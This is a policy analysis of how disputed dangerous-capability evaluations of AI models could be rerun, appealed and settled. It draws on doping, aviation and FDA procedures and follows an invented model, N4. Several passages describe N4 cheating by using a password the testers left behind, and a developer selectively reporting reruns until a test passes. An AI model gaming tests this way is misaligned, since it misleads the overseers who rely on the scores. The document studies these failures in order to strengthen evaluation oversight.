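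In the invented EU case, the AI Office's testers left the administrator's password in a text file, which could easily have caused N4's four takeovers. Under an equivalent rule, Norvik would only have to show that the file was there. The AI Office would then have to prove, perhaps from the logs, that N4 never used the password. This is fair because the AI Office has the logs and Norvik may not. A misspelt name in the report would not shift the burden.

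### What a stored checkpoint can and cannot replace

A stored checkpoint is in some ways better than a B sample. Analysing urine uses it up, and old samples can degrade, but testers can copy a checkpoint exactly and run it thousands of times. If they also keep the harness, tasks and settings, they can repeat most offline tests long afterwards.

Custody is harder in AI evaluation than in doping tests because the developer usually keeps the only copies of the checkpoint, whereas the athlete never takes the B sample home. WADA's *Anti-Doping Code 2021* also lets the agency take possession of stored samples and data without notice. An outside AI evaluator rarely has any comparable power and must trust that the developer has supplied the correct checkpoint.

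Laboratories can also check their instruments against reference materials with known contents. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) has a section on their use. AI evaluators cannot get an equivalent, such as a model with a certified ability to attack hospital networks.

In anti-doping, the B analysis repeats the test on a second portion of an athlete's sample. It can expose a mix-up or contamination in the laboratory, but if the method misidentifies a harmless substance as a banned one, the B analysis may repeat the error. Similarly, simply rerunning an AI evaluation repeats any fault in the tasks or the grader.

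Rerunning an evaluation with better elicitation differs from retesting a container for steroids. The laboratory's skill doesn't change how much steroid is in the container, but the tools and prompts N4 gets partly determine what it can do. A tester who builds a better harness is measuring a more capable combination of model and software. If N4 then takes over the network, the first tester may still have made no mistake.

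The 2021 World Anti-Doping Code allows further analysis of a stored sample after a laboratory has reported it as negative, so authorities can apply methods that didn't exist at the time of the competition. The International Olympic Committee retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games and disqualified dozens of athletes years later. An evaluator could similarly keep checkpoints of cleared models and test them again when elicitation improves.

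The comparison is still imperfect. An athlete's retest shows what was in their body on the day the sample was taken, but retesting N4 with a harness invented in November shows what an attacker can do with it in November, not what was possible in April.

### Reopening an air accident investigation

Aircraft accident investigators can't repeat a crash, so a challenge usually concerns new evidence or a different reading of the old evidence. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets out the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, whose current edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). If new and significant evidence appears after an investigation has closed, the state that conducted it must reopen it. If another state instituted the investigation, that state must first consent.

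The duty depends on how the investigating state interprets "significant", and national law can weaken it. South Africa's *Civil Aviation Regulations, 2011* provide that the minister "may" reopen an investigation if new and significant information indicates that the findings may be wrong, or if reopening it would serve aviation safety. An AI developer could adopt the same two grounds, which would let it act on a serious warning before anyone had shown that its earlier result was faulty.

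A party to an accident investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, or another person with a direct interest in it, can formally petition the board to change its findings or its statement of the probable cause. The petition must rest on new evidence or show that the findings are wrong. FindLaw's *Petitions for reconsideration or modification of report* reproduces the rule.

A petitioner with new evidence must identify it, attach sworn statements or authenticated documents (or explain their absence), and explain why it was not available before the board adopted its findings. The petitioner must also send copies to the other parties, who get 90 days to comment. The board will not consider arguments already made to it.

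A separate ground for error is especially useful. In the invented EU case, Norvik's discovery that the university had tested the wrong company's model might not count as a "new" reason, but under a rule like the NTSB's, Norvik could argue that the finding was erroneous.

Petitions for reconsideration to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sometimes succeed. The board changed its findings and probable cause for the November 2018 crash of a Cessna Citation in Indiana, according to JD Supra's *NTSB Petitions for Reconsideration*. One reversal doesn't establish how often petitions succeed, but it shows that the board is willing to correct itself in public.

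A petitioner who loses with the NTSB has little recourse. The board found that the pilot Georgina Joshi was the most likely cause of a fatal crash, and her father petitioned for reconsideration, according to Judge Griffith's opinion for the court. The board maintains that courts can't review its responses to petitions. Mondaq's *Greasing the Wheels of Safety* explains that the court agreed in the Joshi case because it considered the response another stage of the investigation rather than a final agency action.

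That position is easier to defend in aviation than it would be in AI. The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, and its findings don't by themselves ground an aircraft or punish anyone. Regulators can act before an investigation ends, as they did in March 2019, when authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash. A capability evaluation often leads directly to a release decision, so developers and the public have more at stake in getting its findings reviewed.

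Aviation investigators also deal with some objections before a report is final. The investigating state sends a draft to the other states involved, which have 30 days to comment, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' association, IFALPA. Nothing about this procedure is specific to aircraft, so the AI Office could send Norvik a draft of its test report on the same terms. Somebody would probably point out the password before the result had any consequences.

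In March 2026, ICAO approved changes that deal with conflicts of interest. A state whose independence is in doubt can hand the investigation to another state or a regional organisation, or invite observers. The changes, which apply from 23 November 2028, also clarify that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. Delegation would suit a developer investigating an incident that its own model caused. However, few AI evaluators have the staff and access to take over such a case, whereas states can rely on established investigation bodies elsewhere.

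The aviation rules fit best when an AI test is also impossible to repeat. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, reviewers had to reconstruct what the agents had done from messages, files and logs. For an ordinary offline test with a stored checkpoint, it would make little sense to argue about the old evidence for months, because new runs could resolve the question in days.

### An appeal above the reviewers at the FDA

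Companies can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have a scientific judgment reviewed by someone more senior than the people who made it. A company might do this when the FDA refuses to approve a drug without another clinical trial. FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), non-binding guidance reissued in 2019, sets out the steps. The agency's web page, *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*, still describes the same basic process.

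The company first asks the original reviewers to reconsider. If they refuse, it can appeal to the next level of management, which should respond within 30 days. The response may be only a request for clarification or a meeting, and the 30 days then start again. The company can ask for an expert advisory committee's opinion, but the FDA doesn't have to follow it. After a denial, the company can appeal to each higher level, up to the commissioner, who can decline to take the case.

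An appeal must rely on the same information as the original decision. Even a new analysis of old data counts as new information, because the first reviewers might have decided differently if they had seen it. The company has to take any new information back to those reviewers.

This distinction would help in AI disputes. A more senior reviewer could use the existing record to decide a complaint like METR's objection that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research. A report that N4 does better with a new harness should go back to the testers, since nobody has judged it yet. The rule would be too rigid if it also stopped a reviewer from re-scoring stored logs, which often takes less work than another round of correspondence.

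Golden (2020), in *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration*, reports the FDA's figures for its drug centre from 2003 to 2014. The centre accepted 81% of appeals for review and granted 16% of those, so roughly 13% of all submitted appeals succeeded. The most common reason for refusing to consider an appeal, given in 44% of refusals, was that it contained new information. Companies sought review at a second or later level in only 29 appeals, and just one of these completely overturned the lower-level decision.

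The FDA's count of granted appeals may understate what companies gain by appealing. *Formal Dispute Resolution* (Torrente and Kaur, 2018) describes a case in which the FDA denied an appeal but recommended another way of handling missing data. Under that method, the existing trial showed a statistically significant benefit, and the FDA approved the drug without a new study. Torrente and Kaur, both lawyers, count seven wins among the nine products their firm helped with from 2015 to 2018, though they believe the FDA would record three granted appeals and nine denials.

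The 78% success rate is not typical, because it covers only the firm's own clients and the firm advises against appeals with poor prospects. The case still shows why "granted" and "denied" are poor categories for recording the outcome of a technical challenge. A reviewer of N4's clearance might refuse to overturn it but order a test with a larger budget, and that test could matter more than the refusal.

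Appeals were fast only if they stopped at the first level, where the median response took 30 days. The median was 211 days for appeals that went to two levels and 256 for those that went to three, by which time a developer could easily have replaced the disputed model. The FDA received only about ten requests a year for drugs and biological products, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Dispute Resolution Process Invoked About 10 Times Annually*. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears too many appeals, but the FDA keeps the number down by letting almost nobody except the applicant appeal.

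The FDA's reason is that outsiders are very unlikely to have the information needed to support an appeal. Most people who doubt an AI evaluation are also very unlikely to have the information they need, but in their case that is a reason to give a trusted outsider access. A procedure open only to developers would mainly correct false alarms.

Sending an appeal up the hierarchy also doesn't make the review independent. The FDA's managers don't profit from selling the drug, but the executives above an AI company's evaluation team have an interest in the model's release. At Anthropic, the chief executive already takes part in the final decision, so an appeal to the next level would have to go to the board or another body outside management.

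A right to an expert panel is of little use if the agency can avoid convening one. The FDA has a more independent option, a public board of inquiry based on scientific peer review, but according to Golden it has used one only twice, for the sweetener aspartame and the contraceptive Depo-Provera.

### Complaints and appeals at laboratories and certifiers

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a testing laboratory to have a documented process for complaints and to describe it to any interested party who asks. The laboratory must gather the information needed to check the complaint. Someone who was not involved in the disputed work must decide the outcome, or review and approve it. The standard does not provide a separate appeal or entitle the person complaining to a new test.

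ISO/IEC 17065 covers both complaints and appeals, and someone who took no part in the certification must decide them. An appeal goes back to the certifier itself, which can't assign anyone who worked for the client or advised it in the previous two years. EU law separately requires a procedure for appealing decisions by the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

An AI evaluator could adopt these requirements without waiting for a law. The hospital association worried about N4 could then complain to an outside firm that had tested N4, even though the FDA's procedure would exclude the association. The complaint might fail if Norvik's contract kept the logs confidential, but it would at least reach someone other than the original testers.

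The laboratory standard also requires a laboratory to assess the effect on previous results when it finds that its work did not meet the requirements. Where necessary, the laboratory must notify customers and recall the work. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to trace which past conclusions depended on the two flawed programming benchmarks from which it withdrew its support.

An accredited laboratory can follow every procedure and still use a test that measures the wrong thing. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to validate the methods they develop and evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements, which is much easier for the lead content of water than for a model's ability to help a criminal gang. Also, everyone at a small evaluator may have worked on the disputed test, leaving no one independent to review the complaint. The standard lets the evaluator bring in an outside reviewer,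 and two evaluators could review complaints for each other, provided that neither depends on the other for work.

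## How should a disputed evaluation be rerun?

Many parts of an AI evaluation can go wrong, so when a single rerun gives a different score, people are often left arguing about why. It works better to check the parts in order, starting with those that need the least computing power, and to change as little as possible each time.

The protocol below is the author's own synthesis of existing guidance and proposals. No law or company framework requires the whole sequence.

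| Step | What it can show that the steps before it cannot |
| --- | --- |
| 1. State the disputed claim | Which of the other steps could settle the dispute |
| 2. Preserve the checkpoint, prompts, harness, tasks, outputs and scoring code | Whether both sides are talking about the same test |
| 3. Re-score the stored outputs | Whether the grading was wrong |
| 4. Repeat the original conditions | How much the result varies by chance, and whether the written record is complete |
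| 5. Change one factor at a time | Which change causes a difference |
| 6. Use the strongest elicitation available | What a capable attacker could get from the model |

### From the disputed claim to the strongest test

The two sides begin by writing down a claim that one accepts and the other rejects. It has to be specific enough to test, such as "the 3 March checkpoint, with the original harness and 50 million tokens per run, takes over the simulated network in fewer than 20% of runs". "N4 is safe" is too vague. The harness also depends on the kind of claim. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible set-up for testing what a model can do, and fixed tasks, scoring and budget for testing whether one model outperforms another. If the two sides can't agree on a claim to test, they may disagree about the threshold, which more runs won't resolve.

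Norvik then preserves everything before anyone changes it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment, and separate logs for any AI grader. Testers should also record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test code. The guidance does not cover agentic tests like Norvik's, but says many of the same practices apply to them. Norvik should also save a copy of the simulated network, because updating a program on the network could open or close a route for N4.

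A digital fingerprint can help outsiders check that the developer has kept the right checkpoint. On the day of the original test, Norvik computes a short code from the file of weights and gives the code to someone outside the company. If anyone later changes the file, it will produce a different code. A matching code therefore shows that the file hasn't changed since that day, but not that Norvik used that file in the test.

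Two people who don't know the original score then grade all ten stored runs, including any the script counted as takeovers. In Norvik's case, they find two takeovers that the script missed. OpenAI recommends reporting which apparent successes reviewers disqualify, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. The same should apply to successes that reviewers add. But re-scoring can't show whether N4 was lucky in those two runs.

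To check a disputed result, someone has to run N4 again under the original conditions. If a second team does this from the written record, it also tests whether the record is adequate. The International Network advises starting with small runs to catch mistakes before committing much computing power. If N4 completes an average of 11 of the 30 steps in these runs instead of 19, the two set-ups probably differ, and the teams should compare logs before continuing. When a fault affects only part of an evaluation, testers may need to repeat only that part.

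Explaining why another team got a different result requires varying the test conditions, not just repeating the original ones. Suppose a university reports three takeovers in ten runs but, unlike the original test, used the April checkpoint, a newer harness, reworded prompts and 100 million tokens a run. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change altered its behaviour. Norvik needs causal tests here. Changing one of the four factors at a time would take five sets of runs, including one under the original conditions, and testing every combination would take sixteen.

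The shorter approach can miss changes that work only in combination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier parts of the work to save space. A larger budget might therefore help N4 little with the old harness but a lot with one that condenses earlier work. Running the university's full combination as a sixth set would show whether the separate changes explain the university's result.

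In the last step, the testers go beyond earlier tests and build the best set-up they can with the resources a real attacker might have. They again need separate tasks for practice. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five tasks for informal exploration, then 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Norvik has only one simulated network, so it would have to build more.

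Strong elicitation can overturn a clearance even if every earlier step confirmed the original score. OpenAI recommends calling the score a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. At 50 million tokens a run and a 10% success rate, a criminal group would need about 500 million tokens on average for each takeover, which may be well within its means.

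This order suits a suspected false alarm, because re-scoring may quickly expose the mistake. If a model already on the market may be dangerous, testers should start the strongest elicitation at once and do the other steps alongside it. Finding that the model can complete a takeover without shortcuts would matter more than finding out why the first test missed it.

### Fixing the rules before the runs

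Before any new runs, the testers should write down how many they will make, what result will count as above or below the threshold, and how they will treat cheating and refusals. Researchers call this preregistration. In the version the International Network describes, testers review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends preregistration for audits of AI companies because it stops auditors from choosing their criteria after seeing preliminary results. The temptation to do so is especially strong in a dispute, where both sides already know the first score and which answer they prefer.

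Suppose the threshold is a true success rate of 20% and the runs are independent, so no run can affect another. Norvik wants to show that N4 is below the threshold. A common standard is to exclude a rate of 20% only if a model with that rate would do as badly as N4, or worse, less than 5% of the time. For a model with a true success rate p, the probability of k or fewer successes in n runs is

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

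If N4 takes over the network twice in 20 runs, its measured rate is 10%, but the result does not exclude a true rate of 20%. A model with a true rate of 20% would succeed at most twice in about 21% of 20-run tests. The one-sided 95% upper limit, the highest true rate that the result leaves plausible by this standard, is about 28%.

Five successes in 50 runs give the same measured rate of 10%, but a model with a true rate of 20% would have only a 0.048 probability of getting five or fewer. This is just below the 0.05 cutoff, so the result narrowly excludes a true rate of 20%. With a sixth success, the probability would be 0.10 and the clearance would fail, so one wrongly graded run could change the verdict.

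These calculations also help testers choose the number of runs. A test with too few runs will usually fail to show that a model is below the threshold, even when the model is well below it.

| Runs | Most successes that still exclude a 20% rate | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 10% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 12% | 36% |
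| 50 | 5 | 62% | 96% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% | Over 99% |

By the same standard, showing that N4's rate is above 20% would take at least 16 successes in 50 runs. The plan should specify what happens if the count is between 6 and 15, which would not show whether the rate is above or below 20%. Norvik might promise to treat N4 as above the threshold, or to make a fixed number of extra runs and apply a stricter standard to the total. If Norvik waited to see the count before deciding, it could keep adding runs until N4 passed.

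Cheating can also change the verdict. Suppose N4 takes over the network fairly in five of 50 runs, and in five others uses an administrator's password that the testers left behind by mistake.

- If cheating counts as failure, N4 has 5 successes in 50 runs, which just excludes a rate of 20%.
- If the testers leave out those runs, it has 5 in 45. A model with a true rate of 20% would do this badly about 9% of the time, so the result no longer excludes it.
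- If cheating counts as success, it has 10 in 50, which is exactly 20%.

Counting the five runs as failures may understate N4's capability, because it might have found a fair route if the password hadn't been there. Counting them as successes gives it credit for a shortcut that wouldn't exist on a real hospital's network. In the author's view, the testers should remove the password and repeat all 50 runs. Replacing only the five would be less work, but if N4 mainly cheats when it is stuck, the replacements could make it look more capable than it is.

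Even a "helpful only" version of N4 may occasionally refuse. In a capability test, testers can replace those runs and report how many they replaced. Refusals count as results in a test of safeguards, but a high refusal rate isn't necessarily good. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals, and failing a model that gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a conversation.

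### Why the first result stays on record

After a rerun, a developer may want to replace the old score with the new one, which can hide relevant evidence. Suppose Norvik's first ten runs contained two takeovers after re-scoring, and 50 new runs under the same conditions contain five. The new runs alone narrowly rule out a takeover rate of 20% at the 5% level, but all 60 runs together do not. A model with a true rate of 20% would produce seven or fewer takeovers in 60 runs with a probability of about 0.067.

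One can reasonably argue for using only the new runs. If people disputed the first ten because two takeovers looked alarming, those ten may have included more takeovers than usual. The plan should therefore specify whether the testers will combine the old and new results. Either way, the report should give both sets so that readers can do the other calculation themselves.

If the conditions changed, the testers should report both scores separately rather than combine them, so that readers can see what effect the change had. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report a second time. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* has an appendix explaining the main differences from the first review. A report on a rerun should likewise state why the evaluation was rerun, how the two set-ups differed and which result the decision now relies on.

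### What testers should record

Several groups have published advice on what an evaluation report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for benchmarks related to chemical and biological misuse, developed in consultation with 23 experts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who ran it and who paid for it. The International Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and recommends test protocols that allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and control costs.

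| Source | What testers should record | Especially useful in a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McCaslin and colleagues | The threat, tasks, grading, exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation, number of runs and uncertainty | What would disprove the conclusion, whether the testers preregistered it, and any notable disagreements about the results |
| Staufer and colleagues | The testers' expertise, selection and pay, and their access to the model | When the testers will repeat the evaluation, and what would make it obsolete |
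| International Network, building on NIST AI 800-2 | Full logs, code version, provider, settings and each change made during elicitation | Which logs come from trial runs and which from the final test |
| OpenAI | The claim, tasks, tested system, budget, elicitation and checks for distorted results | How confirmed cheating or refusals affected the score |
| Anthropic, according to Ryan | Statistical uncertainty and the test configuration | Enough detail for others to reproduce the result |

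Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) applies only partly to the N4 dispute, because it defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of specific capabilities. Its advice to check AI graders against human experts works for both kinds of test, but its advice on judging whether a refusal was appropriate matters more for tests of safeguards.

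Testers have often left out information that a challenger would need to assess their independence. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. The scores measure how fully the reports described each subject, not how well the testers worked, and practice may have improved since.

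Small omissions can make a rerun impossible. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it changed ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed this, someone using the published version would have unknowingly run a different test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders reproduce a result, because the model version, harness or tasks may be private. A second tester therefore needs the preserved files as well as the report.

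### How much access a second tester needs

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. At AL1, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers ("black-box" access), but get only basic information about it. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internal workings ("grey-box"), the ability to train it further, and substantial information about it. AL3 gives full access to the model's internal workings ("white-box") and comprehensive information, such as complete internal evaluation reports.

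Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 for even larger advances or when a release decision depends on the evaluation. Most disputes about a threshold would meet that last condition, but a rerun rarely needs everything in AL3. The table gives the author's own estimate of what each step requires.

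| Step | Access to the model | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-scoring | None | Complete transcripts and scoring rules |
| Original conditions | Black-box access to the preserved checkpoint, with the original safeguard settings | The harness, prompts, tasks and settings |
| One factor at a time | The same, with control over each disputed setting | The same, for both of the conflicting tests |
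| Strongest elicitation | At least grey-box access, including further training | The developer's best elicitation methods and results |

Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information and time as separate questions, so a developer can give a reviewer the transcripts alone. Re-scoring them doesn't require access to the model. A developer that considers only the three access levels might withhold the transcripts because they belong to AL3.

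The tester also needs enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't build new methods or repeat tests that failed. The tester needs to keep access to the old checkpoint after newer ones replace it. A developer can preserve a checkpoint for reruns even after withdrawing it from its online service.

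Giving evaluators more access creates security risks. A version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack, and the probabilities a model assigns to each possible word can reveal details of its design. Developers can limit these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts or having them work on site. But the developer shouldn't be able to watch the test, and Brundage and colleagues recommend an environment that prevents this. They also want developers to promise not to keep the tasks or train on them without the auditor's consent.

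Norvik needs the second tester's logs to check for a leftover password, but giving it the full logs would reveal the tasks to it. An independent custodian could hold the logs and let experts for both sides inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who runs the test and who judges it

Running a test and judging its result are different jobs, and the same organisation doesn't have to do both.

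| | Running the test | Judging the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Has the checkpoint, logs and staff, and can start at once | Has a financial interest in the answer |
| Original tester | Knows the set-up and can re-score quickly | Would be judging its own work |
| Second tester | May notice a missing setting or a faulty task | Suitable for a narrow technical question, unless it hopes for work from the developer |
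| Government institute | May be able to handle classified or hazardous material | Unsuitable if its government is a party to the dispute |
| Expert panel | Usually lacks the equipment and staff | Well placed to judge the threshold and the realism of the tasks |

In the author's view, the developer should immediately re-score its logs and show how it did so. A second tester should make the new runs, with the original tester available to answer questions. A panel with no stake in the outcome should then apply the decision rule. If the rule is clear, the panel only has to decide questions that can't be settled by counting, such as whether a run was fair or whether the simulated network resembles a real hospital's.

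A disputed evaluation would still need a separate judge if the government did the testing. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government's testers belonged to the department that had issued the order. A licensed organisation could have been more independent, provided the department couldn't revoke its licence for reaching an inconvenient result.

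Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence they can provide. AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and check that the model they test is the one the company has deployed. An AAL-2 audit might conclude, for example, that the auditors independently reproduced the company's capability evaluations. The two higher levels add continuous monitoring and stronger protection against deception, but they are not yet feasible.

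Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A rerun of one evaluation would cover much less, but a hospital association still might not be able to afford it. The developer is the obvious one to pay, but it shouldn't choose the tester. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may worry about losing future work. Developers could instead pay into a common fund in advance, with someone else choosing the tester for each dispute.

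Strict independence rules could exclude too many people, because many experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a lead auditor couldn't directly hold shares in the audited company, while other team members would have to disclose theirs. Recent employees could still do narrow technical work as subcontractors. Auditors may also own shares indirectly. KTVU reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so an evaluator may come to own a small part of it through an index fund. That matters much less than a former employee's shares, but the rules should specify the limit.

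Brundage and colleagues also propose an independent body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI version could set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials. Having several auditors assess the same evidence would also be useful, and Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring audit quality by how often they agree.

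The overseer would mainly check whether auditors do their work properly. If Norvik disputed a finding, it could correct factual errors in the draft and have its objections included in the final record. Any remaining disagreements would go to arbitration or a similar procedure. If Norvik refused access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about what they couldn't see. These safeguards cover disputes between an auditor and the audited company, so the hospital association would need a separate way to challenge a finding.

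### Should reproducibility be mandatory?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the field has its standards the wrong way round. Researchers who report an ordinary benchmark score often publish their code and data, but developers who claim that a powerful model is below a danger threshold often withhold what others would need to check it. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list each safety claim in a paper and choose one of three forms of disclosure:

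- Public disclosure is the default. Others get enough material to rerun the evaluation, and the authors can draw ordinary scientific conclusions.
- Controlled disclosure is for material that would be risky to publish. A confidential panel or approved auditors examine it, and the authors can make strong but qualified claims.
- Restricted disclosure is for material that the authors can't share even in confidence. They can mention the result as context, but they can't use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

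There are good reasons to keep some details secret. In biology, even a test's questions and answers can contain dangerous information. Publishing a harmless test can also leak its answers. If Norvik published its simulated network, this rerun would be easier, but the next evaluation would be less reliable.

Controlled disclosure answers most of these objections, since the panel can check a result without publishing it. The restricted category is harder to defend, because developers are least able to share the tests that come closest to a real biological attack. Under the proposed rule, a developer might get more credit for a weaker test that others could inspect than for a realistic one that nobody else could see. Still, a result that no outsider can check isn't enough to settle a dispute, however careful the developer was. An institute cleared to handle hazardous material could often examine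 the result on the developer's premises.

NeurIPS can reject a paper, but it has no power over the safety claims a developer publishes in a system card. To cover most disputed results, the requirement would have to be in a law or a company framework. Either could oblige developers to preserve the materials needed for a rerun and give an approved tester access to them, without requiring developers to publish them.

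Secure hardware may eventually make controlled reruns easier. Brundage and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic and the UK's AISI used it to protect the developer's model from the tester and the tester's materials from the developer. So far, those trials have involved only small systems not in commercial use.

For now, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party and including its statement in the published report. The statement should specify what the third party did. It may have read a summary, graded the stored logs or made 50 new runs, and only the new runs would show whether it could reproduce Norvik's result.

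## When should a result stand?

Someone can always ask for one more run of N4, with a bigger budget or a different judge. Nobody could rely on a conclusion about the model if such requests were unlimited, but a mistaken conclusion that could never be reopened would stand for as long as the model stayed in use. Dangerous-capability evaluations have no general rule for when a result becomes final, so most of the rules discussed below are proposals. The calculations are the author's own.

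### The case for leaving a result alone

Customers build products and defences around a released model, and they lose them if the model is suddenly withdrawn. After the government's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the crackdown might weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier the same month. These warnings and customer numbers don't measure damage, but they make it plausible that reopening a result can reduce security.

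Testers are also scarce, and a team that spends a month on an old model has less time for new ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations also take up the developer's staff time and may delay releases. Access isn't guaranteed either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the UK's AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

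Finality also protects against tactical challenges, which can benefit the challenger even if they fail. If extra safeguards wait until a dispute is over, a developer gains from every week it spends disputing a finding of dangerous capability. If a model stays off the market during a dispute, a competitor gains from challenging the model's clearance.

### The case against finality

A result that clears a model is also a prediction about what people will be able to get from it next month, so new tools can prove the result wrong even if the model hasn't changed. A court, by contrast, can close a case partly because the events it judged are over.

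Falling prices can also make a clearance out of date, even if the original score is still correct. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker expects the cost of running a given capability to fall sharply soon after it first appears. Norvik limited N4 to 50 million tokens a run. If the price halves, a criminal group can buy 100 million for the same money, and nobody has tested N4 with that many.

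Some mistakes are also impossible to undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the risk is acceptable in the months between a mistake and its correction. In a post published by METR (2026), an organiser of a large biology trial argues that running a closed model at somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards later. The organiser expressly excludes irreversible releases and cases where the stakes are intolerably high. Someone who expects an attack within days, or doubts that the developer would act on bad news, will reject this argument even for a closed model.

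Separate rules for the score and the permission to release would resolve part of the disagreement. The record that "the 3 March checkpoint changed the marker file in none of ten runs" can stand unless someone finds an error in it, while the permission to sell N4 without a special filter can depend on newer evidence.

### Repeating a test until it passes

Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the developer runs it five times, independently, and keeps the best result, the chance of a false clearance is

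$$1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$$

With seven tries, it is 52%. The developer could run every test honestly and still get a misleading result by choosing among them.

Keeping the worst result has the opposite effect. If a single test raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models, five tests raise at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. A majority vote does better on both kinds of error.

| Rule | Chance of clearing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm about a safe one |
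| --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 10% | 5% |
| Best of five | 41% | Almost zero |
| Worst of five | 0.001% | 23% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

These figures require independent errors. If a faulty script causes all the false clearances, the chance stays at 10% under every rule.

Unreported attempts are the most serious problem. With these error rates, four alarms and one clearance are strong evidence of danger, because they are about 11,000 times more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a safe one. If the developer reports only the clearance, readers see moderate evidence of safety instead, because a single clearance is 9.5 times more likely to come from a safe model.

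A ban on repeats would prevent this, but it would also prevent useful reruns. It would be better for testers to register each attempt with someone outside the company before starting it, and to report every result, including results from attempts they abandon.

### When is a rerun worth its cost?

Suppose an uncorrected false clearance carries a loss of 100, a false alarm a loss of 10 and a rerun a loss of 1. Only the ratios matter. The rerun catches 80% of false clearances but raises a false alarm on 10% of correct clearances.

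Let q be the chance that the clearance is wrong. On average, the rerun saves 80q by catching mistakes. It costs 1 to carry out, plus 1 × (1 − q) for the false alarms. It therefore pays when

$$80q>1+(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when } q>\frac{2}{81}\approx 2.5\%$$

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the chance that the clearance was wrong was 1.5% after the weaker kind of complaint and about 9% after the stronger kind. A rerun would cost about 2 in either case, so it is worthwhile only after the stronger complaint, when it would save more than 7 on average, compared with 1.2 after the weaker one.

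The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | A rerun pays if the chance of error exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 2.5% |
| A false clearance costs 1,000 | 0.25% |
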